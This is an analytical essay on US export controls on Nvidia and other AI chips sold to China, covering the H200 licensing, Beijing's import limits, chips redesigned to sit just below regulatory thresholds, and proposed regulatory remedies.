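A lack of demand was clearly not the obstacle. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the export limits. At list price, those orders were worth more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 per card.

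### Why China held back

Reuters attributes Beijing's restrictions to concern about depending on American technology. Washington had already cut off the A800, H800 and H20 in turn, so a company that built its data centres around the H200 could not have been sure of being able to buy more.

The Chinese government also wanted to secure customers for domestic chipmakers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. This policy has a drawback, because Chinese chips had yet to match the H200's capabilities, according to a November 2026 Reuters report.

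McGuire writes that the two Ascend 950 chips in Huawei's published plans for 2026 have a lower TPP than the older 910C. Huawei does not expect to beat the H200 in computing power or memory bandwidth until the Ascend 960, due in the last quarter of 2027. Even so, Chinese chips were taking over the home market by August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Because imports were blocked, they could sell without being better than Nvidia's.

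Beijing tried to limit the harm by treating training and inference differently. In July, according to AsiaOne, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. China was thus most willing to import Nvidia's chips for training, the work that the US had mainly tried to hinder with its 2023 limits.

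McGuire thought instead that Beijing's earlier resistance to the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. The approval of the H200, a far better chip, fits that theory, but Beijing's decision to keep most of the supply out for the next eleven months does not. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell, but a real wish to protect Chinese chipmakers is a simpler explanation.

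### Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, although its August forecast had assumed none. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's resignation, gave the figure on 17 November and said Nvidia was "no longer shipping" such products to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

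Revenue of $2.4 billion would equal sales of 80,000 to 96,000 chips at the H100's price of $25,000 to $30,000. It can't cover all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since they would then have sold for only $4,000 each, so Nvidia had probably not recorded most of them as sold. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the 25 per cent tariff would have raised about $600 million, far more than the government's share of H20 revenue.

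When Kress spoke, the US government was tightening another part of its policy, which covers data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS filed an interim rule on 16 November and put it into force on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. About 760 H200s reach that threshold. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

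This rule made it harder for Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips outside China, but it does not explain why Nvidia stopped sales that BIS had already licensed. Beijing's import limits and growing pressure from Congress are possible reasons. Between 1 and 3 December, House lawmakers held private interviews about Nvidia's H200 and H20 shipments. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, expects more questions in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).

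### The case for selling the H200

Trump defended the policy mainly on economic grounds. He said it would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler argued that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

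Kessler's first point has a reasonable argument behind it. The main limit had stayed at about the level of the A100 while American companies moved on to much faster chips. If the aim is to keep a lead over China, the gap between the chips each side can buy matters more than any absolute level of performance. The H200 has only 28 per cent of the B300's TPP, and the cap on volume was meant to keep China's supply of any licensed chip well below the American supply.

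Kessler's second point depends on developers' tendency to keep buying Nvidia's chips once they have written software for them. Each sale in China could therefore take a customer from Huawei. Huang had long made this argument. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reports.

### The case against

McGuire disputes the idea that Huawei was about to catch up. He estimates that it would produce only about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. He reaches these figures even after assuming that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. On this view the controls were working, and the H200 would relieve a shortage that China could not fix on its own.

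He also calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could otherwise produce in a single year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, then the largest in operation. Chinese cloud companies could also begin to compete with American ones abroad.

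McGuire wrote before BIS published its conditions, and the volume cap makes his figure of three million look too high. To reach that number, Nvidia would first have had to ship six million H200s to US customers. According to the production figures he cites, Nvidia made at most about 2.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2024 and a million Hopper chips in 2025. Even if all of these had been H200s for US customers, the cap at the start of 2026 would have been about 1.75 million.

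The smaller number that BIS approved could still have mattered. Tencent's 150,000 chips alone would have had more than half the computing power of Colossus, which McGuire puts at the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

So far, China has not gained the computing power that McGuire feared, and Nvidia has not won back the customers that Huang wanted. Beijing's import limits are a large part of the reason for both. So few chips have reached the mainland that neither side's prediction has been properly tested, and there is little evidence of how well the US conditions would restrain a larger trade.

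## Whether any fixed limit on a chip invites redesign

The table compares eight products that chipmakers scaled down to fit US export limits. The last column shows the time from each product's launch, or the first public report of it, to the next US restriction that covered it.

| Product | Limit | What the maker cut | What the limit left free | Margin below the limit | Time until the US responded |
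|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Total transfer rate | NVLink | Computing power, memory bandwidth | 23% | 11 months |
| Biren BR100 | Total transfer rate | Links | Computing power, memory bandwidth | 4% | About a year |
| H800 | Total transfer rate | NVLink | Computing power, memory bandwidth | 12% | 7 months |
| Gaudi 2 for China | Total transfer rate | Ethernet ports | Computing power, memory bandwidth | 2% | 3 months |
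| H20 | TPP for its die area | Computing power | Memory bandwidth, links | 1.3% | 17 months |
| RTX 4090D | TPP | Computing power | Performance density, memory bandwidth | 1.9% | Limit unchanged |
| RTX 5090D | TPP | Computing power for AI | Memory bandwidth | 1.0% | 3 months |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Memory bandwidth, as reported | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity | 0.1% | Beijing acted first |

In every case the maker started from a finished design, reduced the specification that the limit covered and kept another that buyers valued. Six of the eight products were within about 4 per cent of the limit. The other two, the A800 and H800, had wider margins, perhaps because Nvidia chose the A800's link speed before BIS had published an exact number and then reused it for the H800.

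The products differ much more in how much performance buyers lost. The H800 kept practically all of the H100's 16-bit computing power, while the H20 kept 15 per cent.

Makers also redesigned chips much faster than the government responded. Nvidia took about nine weeks to put the A800 into production and 23 days to have samples of the H20. The government restricted Gaudi 2 and the RTX 5090D fairly soon, but only because measures prompted mainly by other chips also covered them.

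### Why products gather just below a line

Economists call this kind of legal line a notch, a point where a small change in behaviour brings a large change in a tax or subsidy. Export limits work similarly, because a small change to a chip can determine whether it can be sold in China. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) studies notches in fuel-economy policy. Under the US Gas Guzzler Tax, a car rated at 14.4 miles per gallon owes $5,400, and a car rated at 14.5 owes $4,500. Raising the rating by that tenth of a mile per gallon saves $900 a car, but raising it further to 15.4 saves no more tax.

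Sallee and Slemrod found a statistically significant excess of models just on the cheaper side of these notches. Models with higher sales were more likely to fall there, which makes sense if a carmaker pays for the adjustment once and saves the tax on every car. The excess was also larger where crossing the notch saved more money.

Canada provided another test in March 2007, when it introduced stepped taxes and rebates that reportedly surprised the industry. Carmakers had already designed and tested their 2007 models but could still change later ones, and they modified vehicles that were close to a step. Carmakers also adjusted their cars to benefit from rounding on US fuel-economy labels, which show whole numbers, so a rating of 29.50 appears as 30 and a rating of 29.49 as 29.

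Getting an AI chip under the export limit is worth far more than $900. Because the A800 had slower chip-to-chip links, Nvidia could take $1 billion in orders for it from just four Chinese internet companies for delivery in 2023.

Notches can also lead companies to invent new kinds of product. Sallee and Slemrod give the example of Indonesia, where motorcycles had a tax advantage over cars. Manufacturers there developed a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, panel trucks with windows and upholstered back seats soon appeared there. The RTX Pro 6000D is a similar hybrid, a workstation card whose expected buyers ran some of China's largest data centres.

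Governments use notches because they are easy to administer and understand. But Sallee and Slemrod calculate that carmakers' adjustments around the Gas Guzzler Tax notches did more harm than good, and they consider a notch an inefficient substitute for a smooth schedule.

A smooth schedule for chips would remove the reason to design them just under a limit, but makers could still improve whatever the schedule left out. Suppose BIS dropped its limit on each chip and instead let Nvidia export a total of 2.4 billion TPP a year. Nvidia could use that allowance for about 150,000 H100s or about a million H20s. The H20s would have eight times as much total memory bandwidth, so a customer that mainly wanted to generate text would still prefer a chip with little computing power and fast memory.

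### Adding a second measurement

When a rule depends on a second property of a product, makers may adjust that property too. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) examines Japanese fuel-economy standards, which set easier targets for heavier cars and change the target in steps. A carmaker could therefore comply by making a car more efficient or heavier. Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers responded by adding an average of 110 kilograms to 10 per cent of Japanese vehicles. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people on the road. By a rough calculation, the added weight cost Japan about $1 billion a year.

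BIS created a similar incentive in October 2023 when it added performance density, because a chip with a larger die could have a higher TPP without needing a licence. BIS did not count blank silicon, the simplest equivalent of adding weight, as die area, but it did count switched-off circuits, so Nvidia benefited from using a full-size die in the H20. Engineers normally try to keep dies small because a larger die costs more to make. *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), a doctoral thesis on chip design, describes the current rules as seemingly counterintuitive to how chip architects work.

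Ito and Sallee note that a second measurement may still be justified when the main one is an imperfect guide to the harm. BIS had such a reason, because a limit on TPP alone would have let buyers combine many small, efficient chips.

### What makes a redesign worthwhile

For a redesign to be worthwhile, a chipmaker needs a cheap way to get below the limit, a specification the limit doesn't restrict that buyers will pay for, and enough sales to cover its costs.

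Disabling parts of a finished chip is cheap and quick, while designing a new one normally takes years. The H20 cost Nvidia more to offer, because each one used a die that Nvidia could have sold in an H100 for about twice the price. The H20 was still worth selling while Chinese companies were buying hundreds of thousands a quarter.

Demand for a compliant chip depends on what else buyers can get, so a weak chip can sell well if the government also blocks stronger ones. Demand for the RTX Pro 6000D was weak while Chinese companies were hoping for the H20 and B30A. A year later, when few H200s were reaching China, three of them ordered more than 3 million of the compliant RTX Pro 5500. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) identified compliant cards and chips rented abroad as China's two routes to Nvidia computing power, and reported that both were running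 short.

BIS can also remove the market for chips made only for China, as the volume condition in its January 2026 rule does, but that condition applies only to chips that need a licence. A maker can still sell a China-only chip that stays below the limits in 3A090 and any limits in the government's letters.

### What a designer can achieve within the limits

Nvidia adapted the A800 and H20 from chips it had designed for other customers. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) asked how good a chip could be if its designers worked within the limits from the start.

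In the Princeton study, Ning and Wentzlaff first identified which chip features the rules restrict, including TPP, bandwidth to other devices and performance density. They then compared many combinations of the features that designers can still choose, a method called design-space exploration, to look for compliant designs that would run large language models well.

The optimised designs were 4 per cent faster than a restricted baseline chip at prefill (processing the prompt) and 27 per cent faster at decode (writing the answer). Decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the rules did not restrict memory bandwidth.

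The 4 per cent gain is more plausible over a baseline closer to the limits, such as the A100, than over an H100. The H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing power, so a chip with the H20's TPP could not process long prompts as fast, however well engineers designed it.

Ning and Wentzlaff studied inference, so the gains they found do not carry over directly to training. Designers should have less room to improve training under the 2023 limits, because training depends more on computing power than inference does. They had much more room under the 2022 limits, as the H800 showed.

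TPP alone is a poor guide to how fast a chip runs a model, so the study also compared measurements that a regulator could use. When Ning and Wentzlaff combined performance figures with limits on architectural features, the range of actual performance was up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical computing power alone. If chips with the same TPP differed by 42 tokens per second, for example, a combined measurement could at best reduce the difference to about one, which would leave a designer little to gain from adjusting the other features.

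Ning and Wentzlaff call this an "architecture-first" approach. They would also replace the current distinction between data-centre chips and other chips, which depends partly on marketing, with one based on hardware features. Regulators could define a type of chip that suits games but is inherently poor at AI.

Nvidia partly separated gaming and AI uses in the RTX 5090D by reducing its computing power for AI without removing any graphics cores. Fast memory is harder to restrict for AI alone because it helps with both games and text generation. A detailed rule could also go out of date even faster than the 2023 limits did when inference became more important.

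### The argument that hardware limits are futile

In *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), Gupta, Walker and Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, make a broader case against limits on hardware. They argue that Chinese companies can make up for weaker chips with better software, and that each new limit then only leads to another chip just below it.

Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, an open model that Tencent released in November 2024. According to Gupta and colleagues, it achieved leading results on several tests, and Tencent's documentation states that the company trained it on H20s. They looked for further evidence in the code and ruled out other kinds of chip one by one:

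- The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia GPUs, so Tencent was not using AMD chips.
- It uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia GPUs have supported only since the A100's generation.
- It lets GPUs in different servers exchange data directly over InfiniBand, a feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products.

That leaves several data-centre chips, including the A100, H100 and H20, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the code cannot distinguish between them. The case for the H20 therefore depends on Tencent's documentation. Tencent also had other chips it could have used for the main training run, since its documentation for an earlier image model names the A100.

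Gupta and colleagues attribute Tencent's success to several techniques. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek-V3. They also cite an Nvidia test on the A100 showing that using 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic can make training up to 2.5 times as fast as using 32-bit numbers throughout. Tencent also used Microsoft's DeepSpeed software to divide the model among many chips, which the H20's large memory made easier.

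These techniques also work on better chips. If new software doubles the speed of both the H20 and the H100, the H100 keeps its full advantage. *Whack-a-Chip* is therefore a stronger argument against trying to keep China below a fixed level of AI capability than against trying to preserve an American lead.

It also makes the H20 look closer to the H100 for training than it is. Gupta and colleagues write that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, citing a Wccftech article whose headline puts the H20 28 per cent behind. For the 16-bit arithmetic that Tencent used, the H20's peak rate is 15 per cent of the H100's.

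Gaming cards provide a better example of software undermining a restriction. Nvidia's drivers, the software that controls its GPUs, stopped RTX 4090s from exchanging data directly with each other. In June 2024 Tiny Corp, an American start-up, released modified drivers that removed the block. Export rules didn't require the block, which was Nvidia's own, but it had helped to make gaming cards less useful for training, and BIS treats gaming cards more leniently than data-centre chips.

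Gupta and colleagues expected the cycle of redesigns to continue because the market was so valuable. They cite an estimate of 240 billion yuan ($33 billion) for Chinese gaming hardware at the end of 2023. They were right, and the RTX 5090D appeared within three months.

As an alternative, they suggest that the government identify the most harmful uses of AI and keep up-to-date tests of how well models perform them. It could then train models on restricted hardware to estimate what Chinese developers can do. They advise against controlling AI software, partly because a US court has treated code as protected speech and partly because the same model can have civilian and military uses, such as finding illegal fishing boats and finding warships. The tests would help the government judge whether its limits were working, but would not themselves restrict anyone's access to computing power.

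In April 2025 IFP used much of the same evidence about Tencent to argue for stricter limits. It accepted that Chinese companies had built strong models with compliant chips but blamed slow updates to the rules. IFP thought these companies would probably have made much faster progress with full access to the best American chips. That is plausible, since DeepSeek's founder had called the chip bans his company's main problem, but nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without the limits.

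### When a redesign means the limit worked

If drivers slow down to just under a speed limit, the limit has worked. Similarly, a chip just below an export limit may be what the government wanted, provided the buyer has lost enough useful capability.

One measure of the loss is how much a Chinese company had to pay to get the same capability from compliant chips. The table compares the H20 with the H800, which BIS had blocked, using two prices for the H20. The first is from server prices reported in early 2024, which were $200,000 for eight H20s and $280,000 for eight H800s. The second is the lower price that Peking University and StepFun researchers used, 35 per cent of the H800's.

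| Capability to match | Cost with H20s, at early 2024 prices | Cost with H20s, at the lower price |
|---|---|---|
| The H800's peak 16-bit computing rate | 4.8 times the H800's | 2.3 times the H800's |
| The H800's memory bandwidth | 0.6 times the H800's | 0.3 times the H800's |

The October 2023 limits therefore made computing power for training at least twice as expensive for a company that had to switch from H800s to H20s. A large cluster would also have needed more electricity, space and networking. But the company could buy memory bandwidth for 40 to 70 per cent less.

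The H800 is much stronger evidence that a limit failed. BIS concluded that chips its 2022 limits didn't cover could be nearly as good for training as the chips it restricted.

The H20 met the standard BIS had set in 2023, which was to hinder the training of large models. The same chip met it less well once developers were using large amounts of generated text to improve their models, because the capability that the limit did not restrict had become more valuable.

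A limit on each chip also does not cap a buyer's total computing power. A company willing to pay two to five times as much can still assemble the amount it wants, if Nvidia can supply enough chips. The separate rule on supercomputers was supposed to address this, but to enforce it, BIS would have had to find out how buyers were using their chips.

### Limiting memory bandwidth

IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the limits on TPP and performance density. The government has since used memory bandwidth in unpublished letters and in the January 2026 ceilings.

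A limit on memory bandwidth directly restricts what made the H20 useful. The RTX Pro 6000D apparently had to meet a limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. At that bandwidth, a card can generate at most 23 tokens per second for a single user of a 30-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits, while an H20 can generate up to 67. Three such cards sharing the model could match the H20's bandwidth, but they would need fast links to work well together, so a limit on memory bandwidth works best alongside a limit on link speed.

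A designer's next step would be to add memory capacity, which Nvidia did not mention in its account of the April 2025 letters. Extra capacity lets an operator fit a larger model or serve more users on each card, though it does not make the memory faster.

Designers could also use a different kind of memory. GPUs keep a model's parameters in DRAM, and BIS's January 2026 ceiling counts only DRAM bandwidth. Nvidia says its Groq 3 LPU, or language processing unit, relies instead on SRAM. SRAM is very fast, and designers can build it into the processor itself, but it takes up so much space that each chip can hold only a small part of a large model.

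In August 2026 The Information reported that Nvidia planned to ship a version of this chip to China by the end of the year. The report said the chip complied with US rules without any change to the silicon, and that Nvidia had adapted the software to work with processors available in China. Nvidia denied it, saying it had "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*. Even if the report was wrong, the LPU shows how to design a chip for generating text that a limit on DRAM bandwidth would not restrict.

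A published memory limit is still fairly predictable, because exporters can check it against a data sheet as easily as TPP. Its main drawback is that it covers more ordinary products. The RTX 5090D, a gaming card, exceeded the reported limit of 1,400. A similar trade-off arose before BIS dropped its link condition in 2023. CNAS's *America’s commercial sanctions on China could get much worse* reported that Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought a limit on computing power alone would be simpler. The article warned that such a limit could also catch chips for video games, a market worth $40 billion a year.

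### Controlling chips by their type of memory

IFP also proposed requiring a licence for any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that BIS already controls when sold separately. BIS could then reuse its existing definitions without choosing a new limit for the whole chip.

Restricting chips by the type of memory they use would make redesign considerably harder. Nvidia could not comply by disabling a few links or processor blocks, because the chip would still contain the restricted memory. It would have to switch to another type of memory, and that would require a different die because the circuits that connect a processor to its memory are built for a particular type.

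Nvidia already has suitable dies in its graphics cards. The RTX Pro 6000 reads its graphics memory at about 1,800 gigabytes per second, less than half the H20's rate but enough to be useful. A maker could also use SRAM, or stacked memory that falls outside the separate control. Because the proposal covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, a maker might also try to sell a similar product as a workstation card.

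This rule would be very predictable for exporters, who usually know what type of memory a chip contains. It would also be blunt, because a slow chip with restricted memory would need a licence while a faster one with ordinary memory might not. IFP acknowledges that this version would be less flexible than a bandwidth limit, which BIS could adjust as technology changed.

### Revising the limits on a schedule

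IFP also wants BIS to update its controls regularly. It proposes a technical team, ideally in the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to forecast which chips will matter. According to IFP, industry researchers and engineers could see almost a year before its April 2025 analysis that chips like the H20 would be crucial to developing advanced models.

Regular revisions would have shortened the H20's 17 months on the market, but a yearly schedule would still favour chipmakers. If a redesign took nine weeks, as the A800 did, the maker could sell the new chip for about ten months before the next revision.

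With a published schedule, buyers would also know when to stockpile, which could cause a rush before every revision. IFP reports that plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before BIS acted in December 2024, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. BIS could keep the new limits secret until they took effect, but companies would then know only the date of the next change.

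Officials would also have to decide what the limits were for. To keep China a constant distance behind the best American chips, they would have to raise the limits by about 64 per cent a year, because the computing power of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled about every 1.4 years. If the aim were to deny China a particular capability, they might have to lower the limits as software improved.

Leaving the limits unchanged also causes problems, because ordinary products eventually reach them. *A Growing Yard*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that this could happen with CPUs, the general-purpose processors in most computers. BIS apparently either did not mean to cover CPUs or expected them to stay below the limits for years. CSET checked more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs, against the criteria for TPP, performance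 density and data-centre use.

### Licensing by letter

A letter lets the government restrict a specific chip immediately and, in principle, without giving designers a public number to aim for. But the company that receives it needs to know what it may still sell. If the reported figures are right, Nvidia brought the RTX Pro 6000D within 0.1 per cent of the unpublished memory limit, closer than any other product in the table. Secrecy seems to have hidden the limit from Congress, customers and smaller chipmakers more than from Nvidia.

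A letter that named a chip without giving limits would be harder to design around. The maker could ask officials about each new product before committing to it, as AMD did with the MI309. Officials could consider the whole chip, including specifications that no published rule covers. But their decisions might depend more on politics, and a competitor could not tell whether it was getting the same treatment.

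Of the four remedies, letters reduce predictability the most. The April 2025 letters led Nvidia and AMD to take combined charges of more than $5 billion, and the government reversed its decision on the H20 about three months later.

### Controlling use instead of specifications

Rules about who may use a chip, and for what, avoid some of these problems because a chipmaker cannot satisfy them by slowing the chip down. But they are hard to enforce after delivery. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes verification inside China as structurally very difficult. Buyers can redirect chips after import or hide behind shell companies, and commercial users are often hard to distinguish from military ones.

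IFP suggests estimating which country a chip is in from the time its signals take to reach known locations, and says this would need no extra hardware. BIS could encourage makers to add the feature by applying looser limits to chips that have it. That would create another notch, but it would reward makers for better oversight. It might not work for sales to China, where officials have already discouraged purchases of the H20 over suspected security vulnerabilities.

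### Following the rules and defeating their purpose

Nvidia has maintained that it followed clear rules. It said the A800 met the government's "clear test" for reduced export control, and its finance chief later said the previous administration had approved of H20 sales. Even IFP, one of the H20's strongest critics, says the American chips DeepSeek used were sold legally.

Critics reply that Nvidia complied with the wording of the rules but defeated their purpose. Gupta and colleagues say Chinese companies use chips just below the limits to "skirt export controls". IFP argues that Nvidia had duties beyond checking specifications and, under the supercomputer rule, should have investigated the size of the H20 orders as a warning sign.

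The charge is most convincing for the H800. BIS had said it wanted to hinder advanced AI and supercomputing, and Nvidia sold a chip with more than three times the rule's computing threshold. Nvidia had a reasonable defence, because BIS had chosen to allow powerful chips if they had slow links to other chips. Officials had reportedly considered that a chipmaker might build such a chip, and they misjudged only how long it would take.

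The case against the H20 is weaker. Nvidia gave up most of the computing power that BIS was trying to restrict, and BIS reissued its limits in January 2025 without covering the chip. Officials could hardly have expected a company to follow a purpose they had not settled. IFP's point about the supercomputer rule is more serious, because it concerns what Nvidia knew about its customers, not how it designed the chip.

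BIS could have written the purpose into the regulations, for example by requiring a licence for any chip that a maker had adapted from a controlled one for China. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo came close to announcing such a policy when she warned chipmakers in December 2023, but BIS did not turn it into a rule.
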